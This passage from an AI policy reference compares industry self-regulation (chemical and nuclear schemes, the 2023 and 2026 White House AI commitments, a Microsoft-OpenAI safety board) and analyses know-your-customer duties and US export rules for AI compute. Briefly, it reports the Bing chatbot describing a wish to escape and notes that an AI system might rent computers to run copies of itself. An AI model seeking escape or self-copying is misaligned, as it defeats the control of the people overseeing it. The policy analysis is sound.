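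The industry later changed the programme. In 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, it responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to a Tuck School of Business summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a US government report credits King and Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

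### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the US companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO supplemented the existing government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the classic account of what followed and judges it a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies were hostages of each other because an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

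The oil spill commission examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked in about 2010. The nuclear industry then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of around 20. Some were permanent inspectors and others were on loan from the industry, including people from other companies who joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, then wrote up its findings. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the plant's own staff.

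INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, and nobody had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Low grades also meant higher insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insured the companies' plants against damage and lost output, charged less for plants with better INPO grades. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried the second option. The law didn't require INPO membership, but the insurance contract made it close to compulsory.

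The Price-Anderson Act created another financial tie among reactor owners. It makes them share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, mostly through premiums that fall due only after the accident. *Senate Hearing 107-666*, a U.S. Senate hearing, put the cover at roughly $9 billion per accident. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the owners each other's insurers, giving each a financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

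The companies used these powers against one of their own, Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but was not satisfied with the response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure mattered a great deal, but it took more than three years and still depended on the regulator's order.

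The industry's record improved. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the late 2000s. The oil spill commission adds that emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, though, because a company also earns more by keeping its reactor running.

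### Why the two schemes may have differed

Both schemes began after a disaster that had hurt a whole industry's reputation, and in both the companies paid for the scheme and set its rules. The differences are in what surrounded them:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | About 160 companies | 26 companies by 2010 |
| Who judged performance | The company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other companies |
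| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment, at most | Dearer insurance, pressure from other executives, sometimes dismissal |
| Government's part | Ordinary pollution law, with no official role in the programme | A regulator that could close the plant |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation |

King and Lenox compare the two cases and stress the role of the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in the result. Nuclear executives instead told Claims Journal that INPO works because chief executives take part and peers criticise each other harshly in private. These explanations are difficult to separate, because criticism from a peer carries more weight if the regulator may hear about it.

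The NRC may also have been a lax regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by an advocacy group, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry and quotes an NRC official as saying in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If that is even partly right, an occasional shutdown may have been enough to keep the NRC's threat credible. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic, has at times faulted INPO for insufficiently rigorous inspections and questioned its independence from the companies that fund it.

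Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, because the schemes differed in at least five ways. The evidence is also weaker for INPO. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but every US nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can observe how a similar plant would have done outside it. After Three Mile Island, the government also tightened its own rules and operators gained decades of experience, so some of the improvement would surely have happened without INPO.

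The oil spill commission gives two more examples of promises that failed without a law to enforce them. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission chose these examples as warnings, so we can't tell from them how often such schemes fail.

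Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few. In most other respects, the developers that made promises to the White House are more like the chemical companies. They compete hard, no US regulator can shut them down the way the NRC can shut down nuclear operators, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The first large set of promises by AI companies to a government covered eight subjects, from testing models before release to protecting them against theft. Wang and colleagues scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two people scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion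 with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 scores of zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Their next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US institute test their models.

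In contrast, all 16 companies published what their models could do. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. One would expect as much from companies that weigh gains against losses under a weak threat. The score for marking AI-made images and sound was also high, at 92%, but half the companies earned it largely by not making models that produce them.

A company can score low without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its models. Some high scores may be too generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company did something because it had signed or would have done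 it anyway.

Some of the trouble came from how the commitments were written. A phrase like "advancing privacy" can mean almost anything, and the original commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House also didn't arrange for anyone to check the results. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments tailored to each kind of company, with a public report after about six months on what each signatory has done.

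The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so they knew that regulation might follow. Executive Order 14110 soon introduced some of it. The evidence ends the month before the order was revoked, so the scores can't show whether companies did less once regulation became less likely.

### Promises in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy shows how easily a company can drop a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

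Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change its policy, and it did not hide the change. The new policy centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may tell outsiders more about the company's work. But keeping a promise to pause would hurt an AI developer's business more than keeping any other, particularly if its rivals carry on. The episode fits the prediction that companies first drop the promises that would hurt their business most. It doesn't prove that a weaker threat of regulation was the cause, since competition alone could explain the change.

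On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

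The auditors are an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. How much they add will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings. A company can drop a voluntary auditor much more easily than one required by state law.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The announcement did not make clear whether the force would check what the companies do under the accord. The arrangement would be closer to INPO if the official could ask for the audits and had a legal power to use when the results were bad, but an official with only the accord to rely on would have little more than persuasion.

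### A safety board between two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more demanding arrangement than a public promise. In its response to the UK government for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the companies established in 2021. The board was to review any new model that reached agreed levels of capability before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said that the companies had taken this step well ahead of any regulation and had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

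An early version of GPT-4 had already reached the public by then. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that Microsoft had quietly tested it in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India. According to Madhyamam's summary of their article, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the users did not know, the joint board had not approved the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it. The blogger thezvi also treats the unapproved test as confirmed in *OpenAI #16*.

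Microsoft's 2023 statement may be accurate, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 later, before its general release. But anyone who read only that statement would have thought the board worked as intended. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* notes that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned from users there.

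In February 2023, the new Bing chatbot produced text declaring love for a *New York Times* columnist and describing a wish to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because it might take time to reduce strange and inaccurate answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, but Microsoft went ahead.

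The companies have not made public how far their contracts obliged Microsoft to wait for the board. OpenAI would have had difficulty enforcing even a clear obligation. Microsoft was its largest investor and only cloud provider, so a lawsuit, or even a serious quarrel, could have harmed OpenAI far more than the breach did. The Indian users were not parties to the agreement and could not have enforced it either. If Microsoft paid OpenAI a penalty, neither company has disclosed it.

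A better contract could have given OpenAI a practical way to withhold the model until the board approved it. It could also have required the board to tell an outside body about any release it had not reviewed. The insurer and the NRC played a similar role for INPO's members, and neither depended on any one plant's business to survive.

### When each form is enough

A regulator that doesn't yet know what a good rule would look like can start with a promise, as long as it sets a date for checking the results and already has the power to impose a duty. If the regulator lacks that power, companies have little reason to expect anything stricter if the promise doesn't work. Contracts work best where the party that would suffer from a breach is able to act on it. Neither a promise nor a contract is likely to be enough when a company loses money by complying and the public bears the harm if it doesn't.

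| Situation | Form that is usually enough |
| --- | --- |
| The partner gains by doing the work, and outsiders would notice if it stopped | A promise |
| Nobody knows yet which checks work, and the regulator can impose a rule later | A promise with an outside check and a fixed end date |
| A government buyer, landlord or insurer can refuse the partner something it needs | A contract |
| The only party able to enforce a contract depends on the partner for money or computers | A legal duty with an independent enforcer |
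| The partner would lose a large customer by complying, and the harm would fall on the public | A legal duty |
| A company that complies alone would lose business to its rivals | A legal duty on all of them |

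## Writing a customer-checking duty for cloud providers

A cloud provider that would lose a large customer by asking hard questions probably needs a legal duty to ask them, and much depends on how that duty is worded. The usual model is the know-your-customer (KYC) check that banks developed, which requires a company to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers run such checks on any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable general model that could have dangerous abilities.

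Under this design, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, and providers would use the chip-hours they already bill to work out which customers exceed it. Customers below the threshold would notice no change. For customers above it, providers would have to collect information about them, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report those who match "high-risk" profiles written by the government. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to turn a customer away.

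Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese companies' use of American clouds. The government can't recall an exported chip, but a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time. They expected a ban to cost American providers business while Chinese companies found other suppliers or built their own.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, a large partner company, called for customer checks in 2023, before any government required them. Microsoft may have been sincere, but it also has a large compliance staff, and a smaller competitor would find the same duty harder to meet.

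### Attempts in Washington and California

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, called for identity checks aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110, required reports on foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Under the proposal, American providers would have had to verify every foreign customer and the people who ultimately owned it, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell BIS within 15 days of a foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied however little computing a customer rented, since a hacker needs only one cheap server.

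Much of the criticism in the public comments followed from that breadth. Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the Americans too. They complained that the proposal covered services with little connection to AI, such as networks that store copies of websites close to their readers. They expected honest foreign customers to switch to providers elsewhere while criminals stayed on under stolen identities, and they pointed out that a provider doesn't normally know what a customer is training. Privacy advocates feared that the proposal would end anonymous hosting, which some journalists and dissidents depend on, and create stores of identity documents that thieves could steal.

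Most of these objections are much weaker if the duty covers only customers who rent thousands of chips, because no dissident rents that many and no provider would rent out that much equipment without a signed contract. The remaining objection is that providers do not know what their customers train. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

California's legislature passed a narrower check in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. It would have required operators of very large clusters to check customers of any nationality, but only those renting enough compute to train a model within the bill's scope, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.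 It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main complaint, that it singled out models by their size and cost, had little to do with customer checks. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it places no duty on cloud providers. California therefore has no second source to compare with what developers report about large training runs.

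The customer check that did become law is part of export control. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that give companies from restricted countries a large amount of computing power. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before BIS had considered public comments. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

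This rule targets companies from restricted countries, so an American or French company could train a dangerous model on the same chips without needing a licence under the new check. Someone designing a safety rule can still learn a lot from it, because its drafters had to make the same choices.

| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | BIS proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | BIS rule, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
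| Who checks | Compute providers | US providers and their foreign resellers | Operators of very large clusters | Chip sellers and foreign data centres |
| Which customers | All above the threshold | All foreign customers | All above the threshold | Companies from restricted countries |
| Threshold | Total operations, revised regularly | None for identity checks | Enough to train a model of more than 10^26 operations | 12 million TPP |
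| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on foreign training of certain models | Records on request | Licence applications and some regular reports |
| Outcome | Proposal | Not made final | Vetoed | In force |

### Who must check

Egan and Heim put the duty on any firm that gives others access to computing power. They also allowed for it to cover technology companies that train models on their own machines.

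Under the November rule, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will serve restricted companies above the threshold. The seller relies on the data centre to check its customers, and according to National Law Review, BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of those checks.

The duty passes to the buyer when the chips are sold. Jones Day explains that even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that it would need to obtain one to serve restricted companies later. If a data centre in Thailand, for example, takes on a Chinese customer two years after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for a licence.

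Because data centres will want more chips, this arrangement gives the US government leverage over those it could not easily fine. It may also lead lenders and others who finance data centres to ask about the customers, since their money is at risk. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns companies that finance foreign data centres as well as those that run them.

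A company that sells chips to a data centre earns money from the sale and usually sees only what the data centre sends it. The two companies can each hold assurances from the other even though neither has spoken to the data centre's customer. A drafter can reduce this risk by making one company responsible for each fact. For example, the data centre could be responsible for verifying the customer's identity, and the chip seller for verifying that the data centre has a working system of checks.

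The control also does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. BIS describes it as a control on computing power in foreign data centres, and it applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The 2024 proposal would have made the American provider identify such a customer.

### Which customers to check

A drafter can select customers by identity or by activity. BIS chose the customer's home country, because a data centre operator can look up a company's headquarters far more easily than it can judge a model. The check covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that Hong Kong counts as part of China.

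The words "ultimate parent" are there to cover foreign subsidiaries. Otherwise, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore to rent the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that an earlier rule on chip exports already covered such subsidiaries wherever they operate. BIS used the same test for remote access in November.

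BIS expects sellers and data centres to look beyond a customer's parent company for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. As the rule is worded, they would have to find out about a Chinese fund's 10% stake in a Singaporean start-up, but that stake alone would not make a licence necessary. Jones Day reads the licence requirement more broadly, as covering companies that people in those countries own or control. A safety rule should avoid this doubt by setting an ownership percentage, as banking rules often do.

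Indirect customers are harder to find. The rule covers access through an intermediary, such as a reseller that rents a block of chips and divides it among its own clients. It also covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them, as Katten and Jones Day explain. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners could therefore trigger the licence requirement by training a model under contract for a firm in Beijing. The data centre would have to know its customer's customers, but it can't identify them from its billing records, so it would have to rely on contracts and whatever the start-up chooses to disclose.

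The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users based on their past behaviour. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A company that uses the exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.

The exemption protects a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on how customers use their chips, which the data centre can't easily verify. The chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, and a retailer that rents 5,000 of them could switch some to training overnight. Limits on use would be easier to enforce if the exempt work had to stay on separate machines, with a cap on how many of them the customer could link together. Much of the work of serving recommendations can run on small groups of chips, unlike training a large model.

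### How much compute

The November rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

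chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit is on total computing power, so a customer using newer chips would reach it with fewer. If each chip had three times the H100's TPP, about 250 would be enough.

The training compute that 750 H100s can deliver in 90 days follows from the formula in the first section of this reference. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the same 34% utilisation as before and 7.8 million seconds in 90 days:

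750 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is a fifth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A customer with 750 H100s would need about 15 months to reach that threshold. To reach it in 90 days, the customer would need about 3,800 chips. The estimate is rough, because a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the number of operations without any change in TPP.

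BIS has therefore set its threshold well below the cluster size anyone would normally choose for a model on the EU's list. That makes sense for a rule meant to deny computing power to particular companies. A safety rule covering customers from every country would need a higher threshold, because at this level it would catch many ordinary businesses.

The duty in SB 1047 went to the other extreme, applying only to clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 34% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster two-fifths as large could do the same in 90 days, so its operator could have hosted a training run that the bill was meant to cover without having to check the customer.

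The BIS and California figures measure capacity, the amount of computing available at one moment, while Egan and Heim wanted a threshold in total operations. A capacity threshold is easier to apply, since the provider knows on the first day how many chips it is renting out. But it doesn't account for how long the customer rents them. A customer with 700 H100s would stay below 12 million TPP indefinitely, yet in two years it could perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's figure. A drafter could close this gap by starting the duty when a customer reaches either a capacity threshold or a total-operations threshold.

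Customers may also divide their work to stay below a threshold. Under the November rule, a data centre operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Katten describes these as digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule is less clear about a customer that rents from several unrelated operators, none of which knows about the others. To stay below 12 million TPP at each, the customer would need about 50 operators for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, which is impractical, but only five or six for a model at the EU's threshold. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate against this, and asked the government to publish guidance on what competitors may tell each other about customers without breaking competition law.

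Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. As developers learn to train better models with less compute, 12 million TPP will be enough to train more capable models each year. Egan and Heim therefore recommended that the government review the threshold periodically with the industry. Providers will have a commercial reason to argue for a higher threshold in those reviews, so officials need their own data on how capable a model can be trained with a given amount of compute.

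### What a provider must establish

The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to collect details including each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. A dishonest customer can fake most of these. Company registers, audited accounts and a payment from a bank account in the customer's name are harder to fake, and it is reasonable to ask for them when a contract is worth millions of dollars.

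Egan and Heim give an unusual reason for checking that a customer is a real person or company. An AI system might one day try to rent computers itself, for instance to run copies of its own program. A provider that accepted any working payment method wouldn't notice. Requiring the customer to be a legal entity with human directors would at least give the provider a person to contact.

A customer's purpose is harder to establish than its identity. SB 1047 would have required the provider to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and to check again if the customer kept returning for enough compute to train one. At first the provider may have only the customer's statement, which it can later compare with how the customer uses the compute.

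A drafter must also decide how sure a company has to be before the duty applies. The November rule uses the export regulations' definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. If only certainty counted, a seller that preferred not to know could protect itself by never asking who used the chips.

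BIS had already warned suppliers in May 2025 about data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes that notice as a red flag, a sign that a forbidden use might be involved, in this case weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that saw the red flag had to consider whether the customer might be doing such work. Since November 2026, the customer's home country and the amount of compute have been enough to require a licence, so a supplier has less room to persuade itself that nothing is wrong.

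### What the government should hear

A provider can report everything it sees, only what it finds suspicious, or nothing until an official asks. Egan and Heim propose that the government describe high-risk profiles and that providers report the customers who match. This leaves less to the judgement of a company that may own part of its customer. The company would also find it harder to explain away a match with a written profile than a vague suspicion. The government would probably have to keep parts of the profiles confidential so that customers don't learn how to avoid matching them.

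Under the 2024 proposal, a provider had to report when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a model that could help with cyberattacks. Few providers understood their customers' work well enough to tell. A better trigger would be something on the invoice, such as renting 5,000 chips for more than 30 days. An official could then ask the customer what the chips were for.

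Under the November rule, BIS learns about restricted customers mainly from licence applications, and also from some regular reports. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent. Shipments under that exemption must appear in monthly reports.

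The companies keep the other records. If a Japanese developer rented 50,000 chips in Norway, BIS might not hear about it, and the remote-access check would not require anyone to ask what the developer was training. A government that wanted early warning of powerful new models would need a separate reporting duty.

### When a customer will not answer

Most customer checks fail when the customer leaves a form half empty and the seller, who wants the business, accepts it. The November rule makes this riskier for the seller. Jones Day explains that a data centre's silence raises a red flag, and if the seller does not resolve it, the rule presumes that the seller has "knowledge" and the sale needs a licence. An unanswered question therefore has the same legal effect as a bad answer, so the data centre gains nothing by keeping silent.

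The rule works less well when a data centre lies. It can answer the seller's question with a neat, false list of customers, and the seller may have no reason to doubt it. Experiments could test whether companies check such lists when a sale is at stake, and researchers have run similar experiments in other fields.

Some honest customers will also hesitate to answer. A developer may not want to tell a cloud provider about its plans if the provider sells competing models, and a data centre may not want to give a chip seller its client list. A drafter can deal with this by letting the customer answer the regulator directly and in confidence. The regulator would then tell the provider only whether it may go ahead.

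Data centres that already have their chips have less to lose by refusing. If they were serving restricted companies above the threshold before the rule appeared, BIS requires them to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. Chips already on their way to a customer on the publication date had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to WilmerHale.

The transition is sensible because cutting off every customer overnight would have broken contracts that the data centres had some reason to think lawful. But the data centres must have the licence by the deadline, and a pending application may not be enough. BIS reviews each application on its merits, so a backlog could put an honest data centre in breach. A drafter could avoid this by letting services continue while a complete application is pending, up to a final date.

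The threat of losing future chips is strongest against an operator that plans to grow, and does little to deter one that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese customer on a five-year contract. The rule also abolished an incentive that could have helped. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS removed its Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which let data centres that BIS had vetted in advance receive chips more easily and so would have given them something valuable to lose.

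### Customers' records and the Stored Communications Act

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing services to the public from knowingly giving a government body a customer's records, unless an exception applies or the government uses legal process, such as a subpoena. A regulation that made providers send customer records to BIS automatically could conflict with this law, and an agency rule can't override an Act of Congress.

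The Act conflicts more with reporting customers than with checking them, since it doesn't stop a provider from asking who its customers are and keeping the answers. Officials can then obtain names, addresses, payment details and connection times with an administrative subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. The Act also has an exception for customers who consent, so a provider could require customers to consent to reporting before they rent more than a certain number of chips. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by including an exception to the Act in the law that creates the duty.

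The November rule mostly avoids the difficulty because a foreign data centre gives its answers to a chip seller, and the Act's limit on sharing customer records, as opposed to file contents, applies only to disclosures to governments. A company's lawyers would still have to consider privacy laws in the data centre's country.

A related limit comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they complied. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general records on request. A new version should let the provider contest a request before handing over records, which would delay disputed requests by a few weeks and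 others very little.

### Compelled reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, and a report to a regulator can count as speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

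A cloud provider that reports a customer's name and the number of chips it has rented is disclosing plain business facts. Courts have long accepted that governments may require companies to report such facts, as banks and employers do every day. The legal risk would be greater if a law made the provider state whether a customer's project was dangerous or whether a model might aid an attack. SB 1047 came closer to this by requiring providers to assess a customer's intentions, though the assessment would have stayed in the provider's files until the attorney general asked for it.

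So the facts on an invoice are constitutionally the safest to require, and they are also the facts providers know best. A drafter who requires only these facts avoids most of the free-speech problem and leaves judgements about danger to the regulator.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out time on a chip sends its customer none of these, and BIS itself used to advise as much. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had backed, would have added remote access to the law. The House passed a version in 2024, but Congress had not enacted it by November 2026.

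BIS can defend the rule by pointing out that it controls the chips rather than their rental. It has long been able to require an export licence when the exporter knows the buyer will put the goods to a forbidden use, and it describes the November rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. This argument is persuasive when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company.

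The argument is less persuasive for chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Brazil signs a Chinese customer next year, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, and only the user of their output changes. BIS has to call that change a transfer, and a court might not agree. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's restrictions on chips that have already left the United States as notable.

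A legal challenge would also face obstacles. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedure for contesting a federal rule, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers. And a foreign data centre that depends on American chips may not want to sue the agency that licenses their export.

BIS also took the unusual step of announcing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, BIS may not have wanted the rule it has to enforce, and partners who noticed might expect lenient enforcement. A law from Congress would settle the question of authority and make a later retreat harder.

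### Customers who move elsewhere

If only American providers have to check their customers, any customer who dislikes the checks has a reason to rent from a foreign provider. This was among the strongest criticisms of the 2024 proposal, which applied to providers based on their nationality. The November rule instead applies based on the chips they use. A Malaysian or Emirati data centre that uses Nvidia's chips has to comply, so customers can't avoid the checks just by choosing a foreign company.

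It could still choose a data centre with Chinese chips. BIS has tried to discourage this as well. Mondaq reports that in its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned companies anywhere in the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the export regulations. But a Chinese company renting Chinese chips from a Chinese provider faces little risk from ignoring that warning. Egan and Heim's prediction about a ban applies here, because the more the United States restricts access to its own clouds, the more customers it sends to suppliers it can't observe.

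Two things reduce the danger. First, the move puts customers at a disadvantage, since Chinese chips have been slower and scarcer than American ones and software written for Nvidia's chips needs work before it runs well on others. Second, the rule is not a complete ban, because a company below the threshold needs no licence and BIS may grant one to a company above it. In January 2026 BIS also began considering licences for direct sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200. A Chinese company with a harmless project can therefore apply openly, and BIS learns something about the company's work from the application.

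BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a worse status under US export controls and new licence requirements for chips. Such threats may persuade the government of a country with many data centres. They suit a safety rule less well, because allies are more likely to copy a check they helped write. Egan and Heim recommended that the United States work towards common standards with other countries, so that a customer who refused to answer questions in one country would face the same questions in another.

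## Checking compliance without taking the partner's word

Under the November 2026 export rule, a data centre can give its chip seller a false list of customers, and the paperwork will look in order. A regulator that doesn't want to depend on such lists can send in auditors, pose as a customer or collect evidence from the chips. Researchers have tried the first two methods in large experiments, though in other industries. The evidence on checking chips consists mostly of engineering estimates and small demonstrations.

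### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s the state has required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures what comes out of the plant's chimneys and drains and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

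Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half of them by lot for the new arrangement, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.
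3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

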